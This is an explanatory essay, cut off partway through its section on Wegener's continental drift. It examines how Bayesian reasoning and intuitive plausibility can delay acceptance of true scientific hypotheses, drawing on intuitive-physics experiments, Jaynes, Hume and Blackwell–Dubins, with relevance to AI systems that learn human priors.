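# When intuitive human priors would have rejected correct scientific hypotheses

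## Prior probability and intuitive plausibility

Several hypotheses that scientists now accept seemed absurd to competent people when first proposed. Many geologists of the 1920s dismissed the idea that continents move, many nineteenth-century physicians doubted that invisible living things cause disease, and Einstein refused to believe that nature leaves some outcomes undetermined. These people knew much of the evidence, but they resisted partly because they already found the hypotheses implausible. Historians and philosophers of science have long asked how such judgements can delay or block true hypotheses, and the question now also matters for AI design. One proposal, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls learning the prior, would have an AI system choose its background assumptions partly by how plausible humans find them. Such a system might reject true hypotheses in the same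 cases where people did.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory has a standard rule for revising an opinion in the light of evidence, which carries the name of the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. Take two rival hypotheses, H and K, and a piece of evidence, E. The prior is the probability that someone gives to a hypothesis before counting the evidence in question, and the posterior is the probability after counting it. The likelihood is something else, although everyday speech uses the word loosely for all of these: it is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence, supposing the hypothesis is true. If H leads one to expect a certain instrument reading in half of all trials, and K leads one to expect it in a twentieth of them, the likelihoods of that reading are 0.5 and 0.05. Their ratio, here ten, is the Bayes factor. With P(H | E) standing for the probability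 of H given E, the rule is one multiplication:

P(H | E) / P(K | E) = [P(H) / P(K)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | K)]

or, in words, posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

Suppose H and K are the only candidate hypotheses, and a chemist starts with odds of a million to one against H. Six experiments then each give a result that is ten times as probable under H as under K. Each result divides the odds against H by ten, so after the sixth the odds are even. The chemist should now give H a probability of one half, up from about one in a million. A seventh result of the same strength would raise it to about 91 per cent, and an eighth to about 99 per cent.

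The multiplication works only if the six results are independent under each hypothesis, meaning that if we assume either hypothesis is true, knowing one result doesn't help predict the next. Six readings from a single miscalibrated instrument may provide little more evidence than one. The Bayes factor also doesn't include the prior, so a colleague who started at a thousand to one against H could agree with the chemist about the weight of every experiment and still reach even odds after three of them. Bayes' rule specifies how to update the odds but not where to start, and in practice the starting point is usually someone's sense of what is believable.

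### What "human prior" can mean

Intuitive plausibility comes in at least three kinds, and arguments about human priors often switch between them. The statement "cold pennies are denser than hot pennies", a test item that the psychologists Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011) gave to students in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, is enough to tell the three apart.

Intuitive plausibility is how believable a claim seems at once, judged by everyday experience. By that standard, the claim that a penny becomes less dense when heated sounds wrong, because a hot penny seems the same as a cold one. Professional judgement is how believable a claim seems to someone trained in a field's accepted theories and methods. A physicist readily accepts the claim about the penny, because metal expands when heated and the same mass then fills a larger volume. Reflective judgement is how believable a claim seems after long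 thought, argument and help. Someone who knows no physics can reach the physicist's answer, given time to think and a friend who mentions that railway tracks lengthen in summer.

Training and reflection both correct intuition about pennies, but they don't do so in every case. A child with an atlas may find it obvious that Africa and South America once fitted together, while geologists rejected continental drift for professional reasons the child had never heard of. Professional judgement is only as good as the theories a field accepts at the time. Reflective judgement has a different weakness, because nobody can say when it is finished. Another week of thought or a better adviser might change the answer again.

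A simplicity prior favours hypotheses with short descriptions, whether or not people find them believable. It therefore ranks Newton's first law of motion above the medieval theory of impetus, although most people find the impetus theory more natural. Under Newton's law, a body on which no force acts keeps moving in a straight line at constant speed. The law takes one line to state and contains no adjustable quantity, but it seems strange because nobody sees an object do this in ordinary life. Carts, for example, stop when the horse stops. In the impetus theory, a mover puts a quantity called impetus into a body, which keeps the body moving and gradually drains away. A full statement of this theory is longer because it needs the extra quantity and a rule for how it drains.

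### Where intuitive plausibility comes from

Developmental psychologists trace much of people's sense of what is plausible to intuitive theories, the accounts of nature that children form before anyone teaches them science. *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* (Shtulman and Harrington, 2016) gives several examples. In the intuitive theory of heat, heat is a substance that flows in and out of things and can be trapped in a container. In the intuitive theory of evolution, species acquire the traits they need. Young children think that living things are the things that move, so they count the sun and the wind as alive but not trees.

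These theories have a reasonable basis in everyday experience. Many people believe that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun. Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues (2021), in *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*, point out that the underlying idea, that closer means warmer, is correct near a stove or a campfire. It fails only when people apply it to planets. Language also reinforces these theories. Shtulman and Harrington observe that "sunrise" implies that the sun moves and "warm coat" implies that the coat contains heat, and a coat does feel as if it were producing heat.

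In the best-known experiment on such a theory, *Curvilinear motion in the absence of external forces*, McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) showed students diagrams of balls travelling along curved paths and asked them to draw each ball's path once the forces bending it had gone. The right answer is always a straight line. *Naive physics*, a Christian Science Monitor report on the study from December 1980, says that 15 of the 47 students had never taken physics, 22 had taken one high-school course and 10 had taken at least one college course. It reports that 33 per cent drew a curved path for a ball leaving a C-shaped tube, 51 per cent for a ball leaving a spiral tube and 30 per cent for a ball whirled on a string and then released.

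The students' errors follow a pattern, whereas students who had merely forgotten their physics might have drawn many different paths. In interviews, some explained that the tube or string gave the ball a curving "momentum" that would wear off, which is close to the medieval theory of impetus under a modern name. That theory also fits the higher figure for the spiral, since a ball that has gone round several times should have taken up more of the curve. European scholars once accepted impetus, and about five centuries later it survives as an intuition among people whose textbooks contradict it.

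Researchers disagree about how deep the belief goes. According to Hubbard (2022), some, including McCloskey, think people hold an implicit physical theory of impetus, while others think people use impetus as a heuristic for judging how things will move. The belief also doesn't seem to be present from the start. In *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986) gave the tube problem to children between 4 and 12 and to college students. Preschoolers and kindergartners did as well as the college students, while school-age children drew curves more often. An intuition of this kind can apparently grow with experience and then partly recede.

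Teaching can also do more than the 1980 result suggests. Only ten of the 47 students had taken college physics, and the study compared people with different schooling instead of following the same people through a course. Donley and Ashcraft (1992), in *The methodology of testing naive beliefs in the physics classroom*, objected that much of the evidence that teaching cannot change such beliefs came from designs with this sort of flaw. They tested students before and after two college physics courses, on problems such as where a bomb dropped from a moving aeroplane lands, and found significant improvement.

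### Timing the conflict

Shtulman and Valcarcel tested whether an intuition persists after people learn the correct science, using a method that works even when people answer correctly. They wrote 200 short statements, twenty in each of ten areas: astronomy, evolution, fractions, germs, inheritance, matter, mechanics, physiology, heat and waves. Half were consistent, meaning that intuition and science agree about them, as with "rocks are composed of matter" (true) and "numbers are composed of matter" (false). Intuition and science disagree about the other half. "Air is composed of matter" is true but seems false, and "fire is composed of matter" is false but seems true. The wording within each set of four is almost identical, so a difference in reading difficulty cannot easily explain a difference in the answers. Students pressed a key for true or false as quickly as they could without giving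 up accuracy. If learning science erased the earlier theory, both halves should take equally long to judge.

In the 2011 version, 65 undergraduates took an average of 3,324 milliseconds to respond to consistent statements and 3,765 to inconsistent ones. They were also less accurate on inconsistent statements in all ten areas. Accuracy fell from 90 to 61 per cent for matter and from 78 to 50 per cent for mechanics, which is no better than chance. Their mean confidence across the test was 4.1 on a five-point scale, so on the whole they did not feel that they were guessing.

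A larger version followed in 2012, with 150 undergraduates. Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think* put the lag at almost half a second, and Shtulman and Harrington reported it for 86 per cent of the fifty concepts tested. The students had taken around three college-level science courses, more than the average American but far fewer than a research scientist, although people sometimes cite the study as a finding about scientists.

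Scientific American also suggested that students may learn counterintuitive facts less well and therefore retrieve them more slowly, without any interference from an old theory. But the students with the highest overall accuracy were especially slow on the inconsistent statements, when good learning should have made them quick. This objection is weakened by the possibility that the best students were slow partly because they stopped to quibble with the wording of some statements. For instance, the scoring counts "a moving bullet loses force" as false, and someone who knows what physicists mean by force may well pause over it longer than someone who does not.

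Tests on scientists provide some evidence here, but it is limited. Shtulman and Harrington gave the same 200 statements to 48 older adults, including ten science professors and eleven humanities professors. The science professors were the most accurate group, and their accuracy dropped by only 9 percentage points on the inconsistent statements, compared with 13 for the humanities professors and 20 for people outside the university. They were still 0.46 seconds slower on these statements, while the other two groups were 0.82 and 0.72 seconds slower. The analysis found no reliable difference between the three lags, but with only ten scientists in the sample, it was unlikely to detect any but a very large one. The results are also limited because, as Shtulman and Young (2024) concede in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, a chemist answering questions about infection is not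 working as an expert.

Allaire-Duquette and colleagues come closest to meeting that objection. They scanned the brains of 25 people with doctorates in physics while giving them statements from physics and biology. Here are the results for statements where the naive idea gives the right answer and those where it gives the wrong one.

| Subject of the statements | Naive idea right | Naive idea wrong | Extra time |
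|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 96.3% correct, 3,542 ms | 80.6% correct, 4,181 ms | 639 ms |
| Biology | 89.6% correct, 3,182 ms | 76.4% correct, 3,455 ms | 273 ms |

The physicists got almost one in five of the counterintuitive physics statements wrong, and they slowed down more than twice as much in their own subject as in biology. Poor learning does not easily explain these results. For the counterintuitive statements, the scans showed more activity in frontal regions that neuroscientists associate with holding back a ready response. This fits the idea that the naive answer came to mind first and the physicist had to suppress it, although the same regions are active in other kinds of mental effort.

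Shtulman and Young tried to remove the conflict between scientific and intuitive answers, using only statements about life and matter. In one study, a hundred students judged these statements. Between statements, some saw scientific pictures, such as force diagrams, some saw everyday ones, such as barbells and bathroom scales, and some saw none. In another study, 138 students took a tutorial that explained the science and refuted common misconceptions. Students who saw the scientific pictures judged counterintuitive statements more accurately than those who saw the everyday ones, and the tutorial also improved accuracy. Neither the pictures nor the tutorial made students faster. Instruction seems to help people choose the scientific answer over the intuitive one without stopping the two from competing.

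These results should be applied to priors with caution, because a reaction time is not a probability. A physicist who needs an extra 0.6 seconds to agree that air has weight does not think the claim is very unlikely. The experiments do support the view that a person can hold intuitive and professional judgements at the same time, and that intuition still affects people who have known better for decades. Every statement in these tests was also settled science, so the subjects had been taught the answers. A scientist considering a new hypothesis has no taught answer to rely on, so there may be less to counter an intuition against it.

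### The absurdity heuristic

When a claim has very low intuitive plausibility, people tend to call it absurd and consider it no further. *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes this as the reverse of the representativeness heuristic. Psychologists already used that term for judging how probable something is from how closely it resembles the typical case. Under the absurdity heuristic, the less X resembles Y, or the more X violates what is typical of Y, the less probable it seems that X is the product, explanation or outcome of Y. An egg that unscrambles itself and water that flows uphill both seem absurd for this reason. Yudkowsky suspects that the reaction is stronger when the absurd thing is part of somebody's plan. A man who reports seeing a little blue man in the street seems odd, but one who means to jump off a cliff because he expects the little blue man to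 catch him gets a much sharper response.

The heuristic usually serves people well, because nearly all objects do fall down. Yudkowsky lists three circumstances in which it becomes a bias. The first is when someone knows the underlying laws and can calculate. A person who can work out how fast a helium balloon should rise no longer needs the observation that things fall, but may still find the calculation hard to believe until the balloon goes up. An example is the radio pioneer Lee de Forest, who was accused of fraud in 1913 for telling investors that the human voice would be transmitted across the Atlantic before many years had passed. The second circumstance is broader and covers overriding information that is abstract but not a law of nature, such as a body of statistical studies that contradicts a rule of thumb like "medicine cures". In the third, the surface regularities themselves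 do not hold over the range in question, but people apply them anyway. Yudkowsky's example is the future fifty years out, though the behaviour of things far too small to see or touch would also fit.

In terms of Bayes' rule, these are two separate faults. The investor who ignores a sound calculation, or the reader who ignores good statistics, has evidence with a large Bayes factor but fails to multiply the prior odds by it. Where the surface regularities no longer hold, the prior itself is wrong, because it rests on experience of a different range of things. Paying more attention to the evidence corrects the first fault, but it corrects the second only slowly, and only if evidence is available.

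Yudkowsky does not conclude that anything is possible, and says that no event of the twentieth century, however absurd it would have sounded in the nineteenth, broke the law of conservation of energy. A reader replied that nuclear reactions do break that law as people understood it in 1850, and that physicists kept it by redefining mass as a form of energy. Another reader pointed out that "absurd" can mean either that a claim lacks surface plausibility or that its probability is below about one in a thousand. Lack of surface plausibility is some evidence against a claim, but it cannot by itself justify assigning such a low probability to a prediction about the distant future.

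The heuristic is also probably indispensable. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, Alexander (2022) defends having laughed at Neom, a Saudi plan for a building as tall as a skyscraper and as long as Ireland. He could have calculated that the building would cost ten times its budget, but that conclusion depends on the premise that the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. To defend that premise, he would have to assume that they have no secret construction technology, and he would dismiss the idea of such technology as absurd too. Every chain of reasons stops at a premise that the reasoner accepts because its denial seems ridiculous. Alexander says that Yudkowsky's three circumstances help a person who already has the contrary facts, but give little guidance to someone thinking alone who must decide whether to look for them.

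Alexander's suggestions are modest. One is to track how often your predictions come true. If things you call one-in-a-hundred chances happen a third of the time, you are dismissing claims too early. Another is to ask why a claim came to your attention. Someone who wonders, for no reason, whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058 can dismiss the idea at once. But when a government announces a project or a trained scientist proposes a theory, that is itself evidence, and a sceptic should be able to explain why they would say it if it were false. Alexander finds this easy for Neom, which he explains by a megalomaniac ruler and frightened advisers. He admits that he hates this way of arguing, because he thinks guessing at people's motives always fails, but he has nothing better to offer.

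## How a prior can delay or block a true hypothesis

A person who finds a true hypothesis absurd may accept it late or never, depending on where that judgement enters Bayes' rule. The judgement can do damage in six ways. The prior may be low, it may be zero, or it may not exist because nobody has thought of the hypothesis. People may also attribute strange results to error or fraud, misjudge what the hypothesis predicts, or think it too unlikely to be worth an experiment. New results are sure to correct only a low prior, and even that can take a long time.

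### Low priors

Log loss is a common measure of how much a bad prior worsens predictions. Before each observation, a forecaster states a probability for every possible outcome. If she gave probability q to the outcome that then occurs, her loss is log₂(1/q) bits. She loses 1 bit if she gave that outcome a probability of one half, about 10 bits if she gave it one thousandth, and nothing if she was sure of it. Her losses over a series of observations add up to the log loss of the whole series, because the probability of the series is the product of the probabilities she gave at each step.

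A Bayesian who has not settled on one hypothesis forecasts with a mixture, the average of all the hypotheses' forecasts weighted by their current probabilities. Let x be the whole series, H the true hypothesis and p its prior. The mixture's probability for x, written M(x), is a sum with one term for each hypothesis, and each term is a prior multiplied by a likelihood. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for H alone:

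M(x) ≥ p × P(x | H)

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call this property dominance. Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives

log₂(1/M(x)) ≤ log₂(1/P(x | H)) + log₂(1/p)

The left side is the mixture's total loss. The first term on the right is the total loss of someone who believed H from the start, so the Bayesian's total loss exceeds that person's by at most log₂(1/p) bits. For a prior of one in a million, the limit is 19.9 bits however long the series runs. Averaged over ten thousand observations, that is 0.002 bits each. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) gives the same derivation in three lines.

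Bayes' rule also gives the exact gap at any moment, log₂(posterior/prior). The chemist who started at a million to one against H had lost 18.9 of the 19.9 bits by the time six results had brought the odds to even. Nearly all the loss from a low prior occurs before the person believes the hypothesis.

If H leaves nothing to chance, the number of wrong predictions has a similar limit. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the doctoral thesis of the AI researcher Jan Leike, explains why. A forecaster who always names the outcome she thinks most probable is wrong only when she gave the actual outcome a probability of one half or less. Each mistake therefore at least halves the probability she has given to the series of outcomes so far. It cannot fall below p, so with a prior of one in a million she can make at most 19 mistakes.

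Very low priors do little harm by this measure, since going from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the limit, from about 10 bits to about 20. But the limit doesn't account for the time between observations. A chemist who gets a decisive result every week will change her mind within two months, while one who gets a decisive result every ten years may not do so in her lifetime. The limit also leaves out any harm people do in the meantime by acting on the false hypothesis. And if H and its rival predict the same observations, the Bayesian's forecasts don't suffer, but she never learns which hypothesis is true, because the posterior stays equal to the prior.

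### A prior of zero

If p is zero, log₂(1/p) has no finite value and the limit disappears. This is because the odds form of Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by a Bayes factor, and zero times any Bayes factor is still zero. In *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), a chapter of his textbook, the physicist E. T. Jaynes asks what probability a reader would give to a man having perfect extrasensory perception. He calls zero "too dogmatic" because no amount of evidence could then change it.

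The statistician Dennis Lindley named the remedy Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 appeal to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken. According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, nobody should give an event probability 0 unless logic shows it to be false, or probability 1 unless logic shows it to be true. Lindley would give even the claim that the moon is made of green cheese a probability of one in a million, because if he gave it 0, astronauts could bring back samples of the cheese without changing his mind.

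A stranger owns two fair coins and one with heads on both sides. He picks one and tosses three heads. An observer who thinks he chose at random starts with a probability of 1/3 for the two-headed coin, and raises it to 80 per cent after these three heads and to 99.8 per cent after ten. A second observer is certain that the stranger would never cheat and gives the two-headed coin a probability of zero. If the stranger is using the two-headed coin, the first observer's total log loss from predicting the tosses will never exceed 1.6 bits, while the second observer's grows by one bit with every toss.

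Few scientists would explicitly assign zero probability to a hypothesis in their own field, but they can get the same effect by calling it impossible and never returning to it, or by building a statistical model that leaves it out. Particle physicists, by contrast, have kept open the possibility that protons decay. Nobody has ever seen it happen, but physicists have built large detectors to watch for it, and the expense would make no sense if they gave decay no chance.

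### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

An unconceived alternative is a hypothesis that fits the evidence but that nobody has yet thought of, so it has no prior probability for evidence to raise. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that there are normally such alternatives to the theories scientists hold. He points out that scientists repeatedly failed to think of theories that their successors later accepted, although those theories fitted the evidence of the day about as well as the ones they held. Today's scientists have probably missed some too, though perhaps fewer, because there are many more of them and they may search more thoroughly. It is hard to see how anybody could count the theories still missing.

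Bayes' rule does not show when the true hypothesis is missing from the list. Suppose someone considers only two possibilities for a coin, that it is fair and that it has two heads, but it is actually weighted and lands heads nine times in ten. The first tail rules out the two-headed coin. The fair coin then has probability 1 and keeps it through every later toss, because the rule only compares the listed hypotheses with each other and no other is left. This remains so even if a hundred tosses give 90 heads, which might well happen, though a fair coin would give that many or more less than once in 10¹⁶ attempts. The person could notice the problem by checking whether the data would be surprising even under the best hypothesis, but the check would not supply a better one.

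Theorems about Bayesian prediction usually assume that the set of hypotheses includes the true distribution, as *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* does. No such set can cover every possibility. Leike's thesis gives a construction by the AI researcher Shane Legg that defeats any forecaster of 0s and 1s by making each digit the one the forecaster thinks less likely. The forecaster is then wrong every time, even though anyone who knows the rule could predict every digit. A person can reserve some probability for "something else", but "something else" makes no predictions of its own.

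Thinking of the right hypothesis may require most of the evidence needed to confirm it. In *Privileging the Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky imagines a billion boxes, one of which holds a diamond, and detectors that each supply one bit of evidence. It takes 27 bits to narrow the search to ten boxes and only 4 more to pick the right one with better than even odds. He uses this to warn against taking up ideas for no reason. If the police in a town of a million people have no clues, a detective who suggests investigating Mortimer Snodgrass has skipped nearly all the evidence he would need.

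The same arithmetic can also favour a strange hypothesis. A scientist who proposes one after years of work on the data has probably already gathered most of those 27 bits of evidence. A critic who gives it the prior of a box picked at random ignores that work. It is harder to say how much credit to give, because people also reach hypotheses by wishful thinking, and an outsider may not be able to tell the difference.

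### When doubt absorbs the evidence

In an experiment reported in 1954, Mrs Gloria Stewart guessed cards she could not see, with a one-in-five chance of being right each time. *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of Jaynes's chapter, analyses the results. In 37,100 trials, chance alone should have given about 7,420 correct guesses, with a standard deviation of 77. She made 9,410, which is 25.8 standard deviations too many. Suppose she could sense the cards well enough to be right 25.36 per cent of the time. The Bayes factor for that hypothesis over pure chance is about 10¹³⁶.

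Jaynes put his prior for extrasensory perception at about one in ten billion. Raising that to even odds takes about 33 bits of evidence, and Mrs Stewart's score provides about 450. He still did not believe in her powers, and he argued that his disbelief followed from Bayes' rule.

The calculation had left out other explanations. Somebody might have made mistakes in the records or dropped the days when Mrs Stewart did badly. She might have used a small mirror, or the experimenters might have made the whole thing up. Jaynes calls all of these deception, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. He thought each was more probable than telepathy beforehand, and each was about as likely to produce the reported score. The score therefore raised the probability of both deception and telepathy, and the ratio between them stayed about the same.

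Suppose a strange hypothesis has a prior of one in a million, and error or fraud has a prior of one in a thousand. Both predict the data perfectly. An ordinary hypothesis has the remaining prior probability and gives the data a probability of one in a billion.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability it gives the data | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strange | 0.000001 | 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0999% |
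| Error or fraud | 0.001 | 1 | 10⁻³ | 99.9% |
| Ordinary | 0.998999 | 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻⁹ | 0.0001% |

Without the row for error or fraud, the strange hypothesis would finish at 99.9 per cent, but including it limits the rise to a thousandfold, ending near 0.1 per cent. Even if the data were so striking that the ordinary hypothesis gave them a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the strange one would still finish just under 0.1 per cent, because its ceiling depends only on how its prior compares with that of error or fraud. Jaynes similarly argues that the more sensational the reports from believers in telepathy, the more strongly they lead a sceptic to suspect deception.

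Evidence can raise the ceiling on a strange hypothesis's probability only if error or fraud would be unlikely to produce the same evidence. Suppose the hypothesis has a prior probability of one in a million, and three teams repeat the experiment, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a blunder or fraud that would give a positive result. After two positive results, the hypothesis is as probable as error or fraud, because the chance that both teams failed is also one in a million. After three, its probability is 99.9 per cent. But if all the teams used the same faulty instrument, three positive results are little better as evidence than one.

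Jaynes experienced this himself. He and a colleague, G. L. Bretthorst, found a way of analysing signals that improved resolution by orders of magnitude. He thought that people would have believed a claimed improvement of 50 per cent at once, but at first they thought it more likely that the two were charlatans than that any method could be so good. Bretthorst and Jaynes won them over by giving away the computer programs, so that doubters could try the method on data they chose themselves.

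Jaynes reports that later investigators found further evidence of deception in Mrs Stewart's case, so the sceptics seem to have been right. But they would have reasoned the same way if she had been telepathic. Jaynes also notes that in Laplace's youth, educated Frenchmen dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky as ignorant folklore. They changed their minds after a fall at Laigle in 1803 left fragments that Jean-Baptiste Biot and other scientists could study. These were much harder than stories to dismiss as imagination.

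### The Indian prince

In his 1748 essay *Of Miracles*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argues that testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event itself. He mentions an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports he heard about the effects of frost. Hume thinks the prince "reasoned justly", and that it naturally took very strong testimony to persuade him of something so unlike anything he had seen.

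Millican (2025) points out in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'* that if the prince was right to disbelieve reports of frost, it may seem to follow that nobody should ever accept testimony about a surprising new phenomenon, and science could not advance. Hume adds a note to avoid this conclusion, arguing that frost was outside the prince's experience but did not contradict it, because he had never been in a cold country. Hume also says the prince could not have guessed it by analogy, because water turns from liquid to solid in a moment rather than thickening gradually as it cools.

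Hume's note about the prince gives his argument less support than it needs. The prince had only seen water in warm weather, so he had little reason to hold a strong opinion about how it behaves in the cold, and his prior for frost should not have been extremely low. He had probably also seen molten metal harden as it cooled, which is somewhat like water freezing. If his uniform experience of liquid water had counted as complete proof, his prior would have been zero and no testimony could have persuaded him. Hume does not go that far, since he allows that strong testimony would have been enough to persuade the prince.

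How strong the testimony must be depends on how likely liars are to tell the same story. Suppose the prince gives frost a prior of one in a million, thinks that one traveller in ten makes things up, and expects every honest traveller from the north to mention frost if it existed. If liars choose evenly among a thousand marvels, a given traveller has only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of inventing frost. One report then raises the prince's probability for frost to about 1 per cent, and a second, independent report raises it to about 99 per cent. But if every liar reports frost, each report has a Bayes factor of only ten, and he needs six independent reports to reach even odds.

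Hume's maxim leaves out this difference. Millican shows that it gives the right answer in cases like a yes-or-no test for a rare disease, which can go wrong in only one way, but runs into trouble when a false report could have taken several forms. The prince was entitled to doubt the first traveller, but if he had kept doubting after several travellers who had never met told him the same odd story, he would have given their agreement no weight.

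### Misjudging what the hypothesis predicts

The examples so far assume that everyone agrees about the likelihoods, but people can get these wrong too, especially for a hypothesis they find bizarre and have not thought through. Suppose again that H actually gives a result a probability of 0.5 and K gives it 0.05, a Bayes factor of ten. A critic who thinks that H gives the result a probability of only 0.005 will divide the odds on H by ten instead of multiplying them by ten. After six such results, the odds should have moved by a factor of a million towards H, but the critic has moved them by a factor of a million towards K, and each further result increases the error. The limit of log₂(1/p) does not apply here, because the critic gave the prior p to a distorted version of H.

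Opponents of the idea that the Earth moves misjudged what would happen if it did. They argued that if the Earth turned, a stone dropped from a tower would be left behind and land well to the west. Stones land at the foot of the tower, and the critics took this as strong evidence for a stationary Earth. But on a turning Earth the stone shares the tower's motion and also lands very nearly at its foot, so the observation hardly distinguishes the two hypotheses. The same intuition makes people misjudge where a bomb dropped from a moving aeroplane will land.

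A second objection to the Earth's motion was better reasoned. If the Earth travels round the Sun, nearer stars should appear to shift against farther ones over a year, and nobody could see this happen. The shift would be too small to see if the stars were extremely far away, so the likelihood of seeing no shift, given a moving Earth, depended on how probable such distances seemed. Someone who gave them a 1% probability would have counted the missing shift as a Bayes factor of up to 100 against a moving Earth. Intuitive plausibility therefore entered the calculation twice, through the prior for the Earth's motion and through the likelihood, where it was much harder to notice. Astronomers first measured the shift in the 1830s.

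### Experiments nobody runs

Bayes' rule revises an opinion only when evidence arrives, and somebody usually has to pay for the evidence. Suppose an experiment costs C and is certain to settle whether H is true, and suppose that finding H true would be worth V. A person who goes by expected value will run the experiment only if

p × V > C

If the experiment costs £100,000 and the discovery would be worth £1 billion, it is worth running only when the prior for H is above one in ten thousand. A scientist who gives H one chance in a thousand should run the experiment, even though she is 99.9 per cent sure that H is false. A scientist who gives H one chance in a million should not, because her expected return is only £1,000. Philosophers of science call the decision to test a hypothesis "pursuit" and distinguish it from belief, because sensible people often test hypotheses they do not believe.

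Given her own beliefs, the second scientist has made no error, but if H is true she will not find out. She makes no forecasts, so she has no log loss. This satisfies the limit on log loss but does not help her learn whether H is true. Others may then mistakenly treat the lack of supporting results as evidence against H. If nobody has tested H, there will be no results whether or not H is true, so their absence has a Bayes factor of one.

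A low prior is more likely to block a true hypothesis when all scientists share it. If a thousand laboratories all give the hypothesis a one-in-a-million chance, none of them tests it. If their opinions vary and one laboratory thinks the hypothesis likely enough to test, it runs the experiment, and the others can learn from the result if they are willing to read the report. Hume thought that sensible people should reject a miracle ascribed to a new religion "without farther examination". This policy may save a lot of time with miracles, but applied to strange hypotheses in general, it would leave low priors in place for good.

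### When opinions must converge

People sometimes defend subjective priors by saying that their influence disappears as evidence accumulates. The best-known theorem behind this claim was published by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962. Let Q be one person's probabilities for an endless series of observations, and let P be either another person's probabilities or the true ones. The theorem assumes that P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, meaning that any event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. This includes events that depend on the whole series, such as the long-run share of heads being exactly one half. If the assumption holds, then with probability one under P, the largest difference between the two forecasts of any future event shrinks towards zero as observations accumulate.

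A mixture that gives the true hypothesis any positive prior meets the condition. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition is essentially necessary for opinions to merge in this sense. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) calls the condition restrictive and notes that the theorem gives no result where it fails.

Shared evidence can fail to bring two people to agreement even if neither rules out anything they could ever see. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of one forecaster who is certain that a coin lands heads a third of the time and another who is certain that it lands heads a quarter of the time. Both give every finite sequence of heads and tails a positive probability, yet they will never agree, because each is certain of a long-run frequency that the other gives probability zero. They still make the same number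 of mistakes when guessing the next toss, because both always guess tails.

The six failures bear on the theorem in different ways.

| Failure | What it does to the theorem's assumptions | Effect of more evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Low but positive prior | Leaves them intact | Forecasts come right, at a cost of at most log₂(1/p) bits |
| Prior of zero | Usually breaks absolute continuity | None on the hypothesis itself |
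| Unconceived alternative | Usually breaks absolute continuity | A false hypothesis may become nearly certain |
| Doubt about the evidence | Can leave them intact | Forecasts of reports agree, but beliefs about their cause may not |
| Misjudged predictions | Can break absolute continuity, because the true forecasts are missing | Belief may move away from the truth |
| Experiment not run | Cuts off the series of observations | None arrives |

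Doubt about the evidence is a special case because Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is about observations, not their causes. Someone who believes Mrs Stewart is telepathic and someone who believes the results are fraudulent may come to expect exactly the same scores in the next published report. Their opinions will then have merged in the theorem's sense, even though they disagree as much as ever about what produced the scores.

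A prior of zero is sometimes less serious than Cromwell's rule suggests. Suppose someone spreads their prior evenly over every possible bias of a coin. Each exact bias then has a prior of zero, since there are infinitely many of them. Their forecast for the next toss still approaches the true bias as they see more tosses, because the biases very close to the true one together have a positive prior and make almost the same predictions. Someone who allows only for a fair coin or a two-headed one has no hypothesis that close to a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. The first tail rules out the two-headed coin, and they will then forecast heads at one half forever.

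## Continental drift and the missing mechanism

In January 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved thousands of kilometres apart. Most geologists in North America, and many in Britain, rejected the idea in the 1920s, but by the early 1970s it was standard geology. Textbooks usually explain the delay by saying that Wegener knew of no force strong enough to move a continent. The Cambridge geophysicist Harold Jeffreys had correctly calculated that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak. Drift is therefore a harder case than Hume's Indian prince, because the sceptics had good physics to support them, while the prince had only his own experience of warm water.

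### Wegener's evidence

Wegener got the idea from an atlas, where he noticed that the east coast of South America seems to fit against the west coast of Africa, and that the edges of the continental shelves, the shallow, submerged borders of the continents, fit even better. He took it no further until the autumn of 1911, when he read that fossils of the same land animals and plants occur on both sides of the Atlantic. Scientific American's *January 6, 1912*, named for the date of his first lecture, lists the evidence he then collected from other people's publications, including the coastlines, the fossils, similar rocks on facing coasts and traces of ancient climates.

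One of the rock matches was between two belts of folded mountains of similar age and structure, one crossing South Africa from east to west and the other crossing the province of Buenos Aires. The belts line up when the two continents are fitted together. In his book *The Origin of Continents and Oceans*, which went through four editions between 1915 and 1929, Wegener compared such matches to lines of print that continue from one piece of a torn newspaper to the next. He supposed that the mountains alone gave odds of ten to one in favor of his theory, and because he counted at least six independent matches, he put the combined odds at a million to one. As with the chemist's six experiments, multiplying the odds is valid only if the matches are independent. His critics also denied that several of the matches existed.

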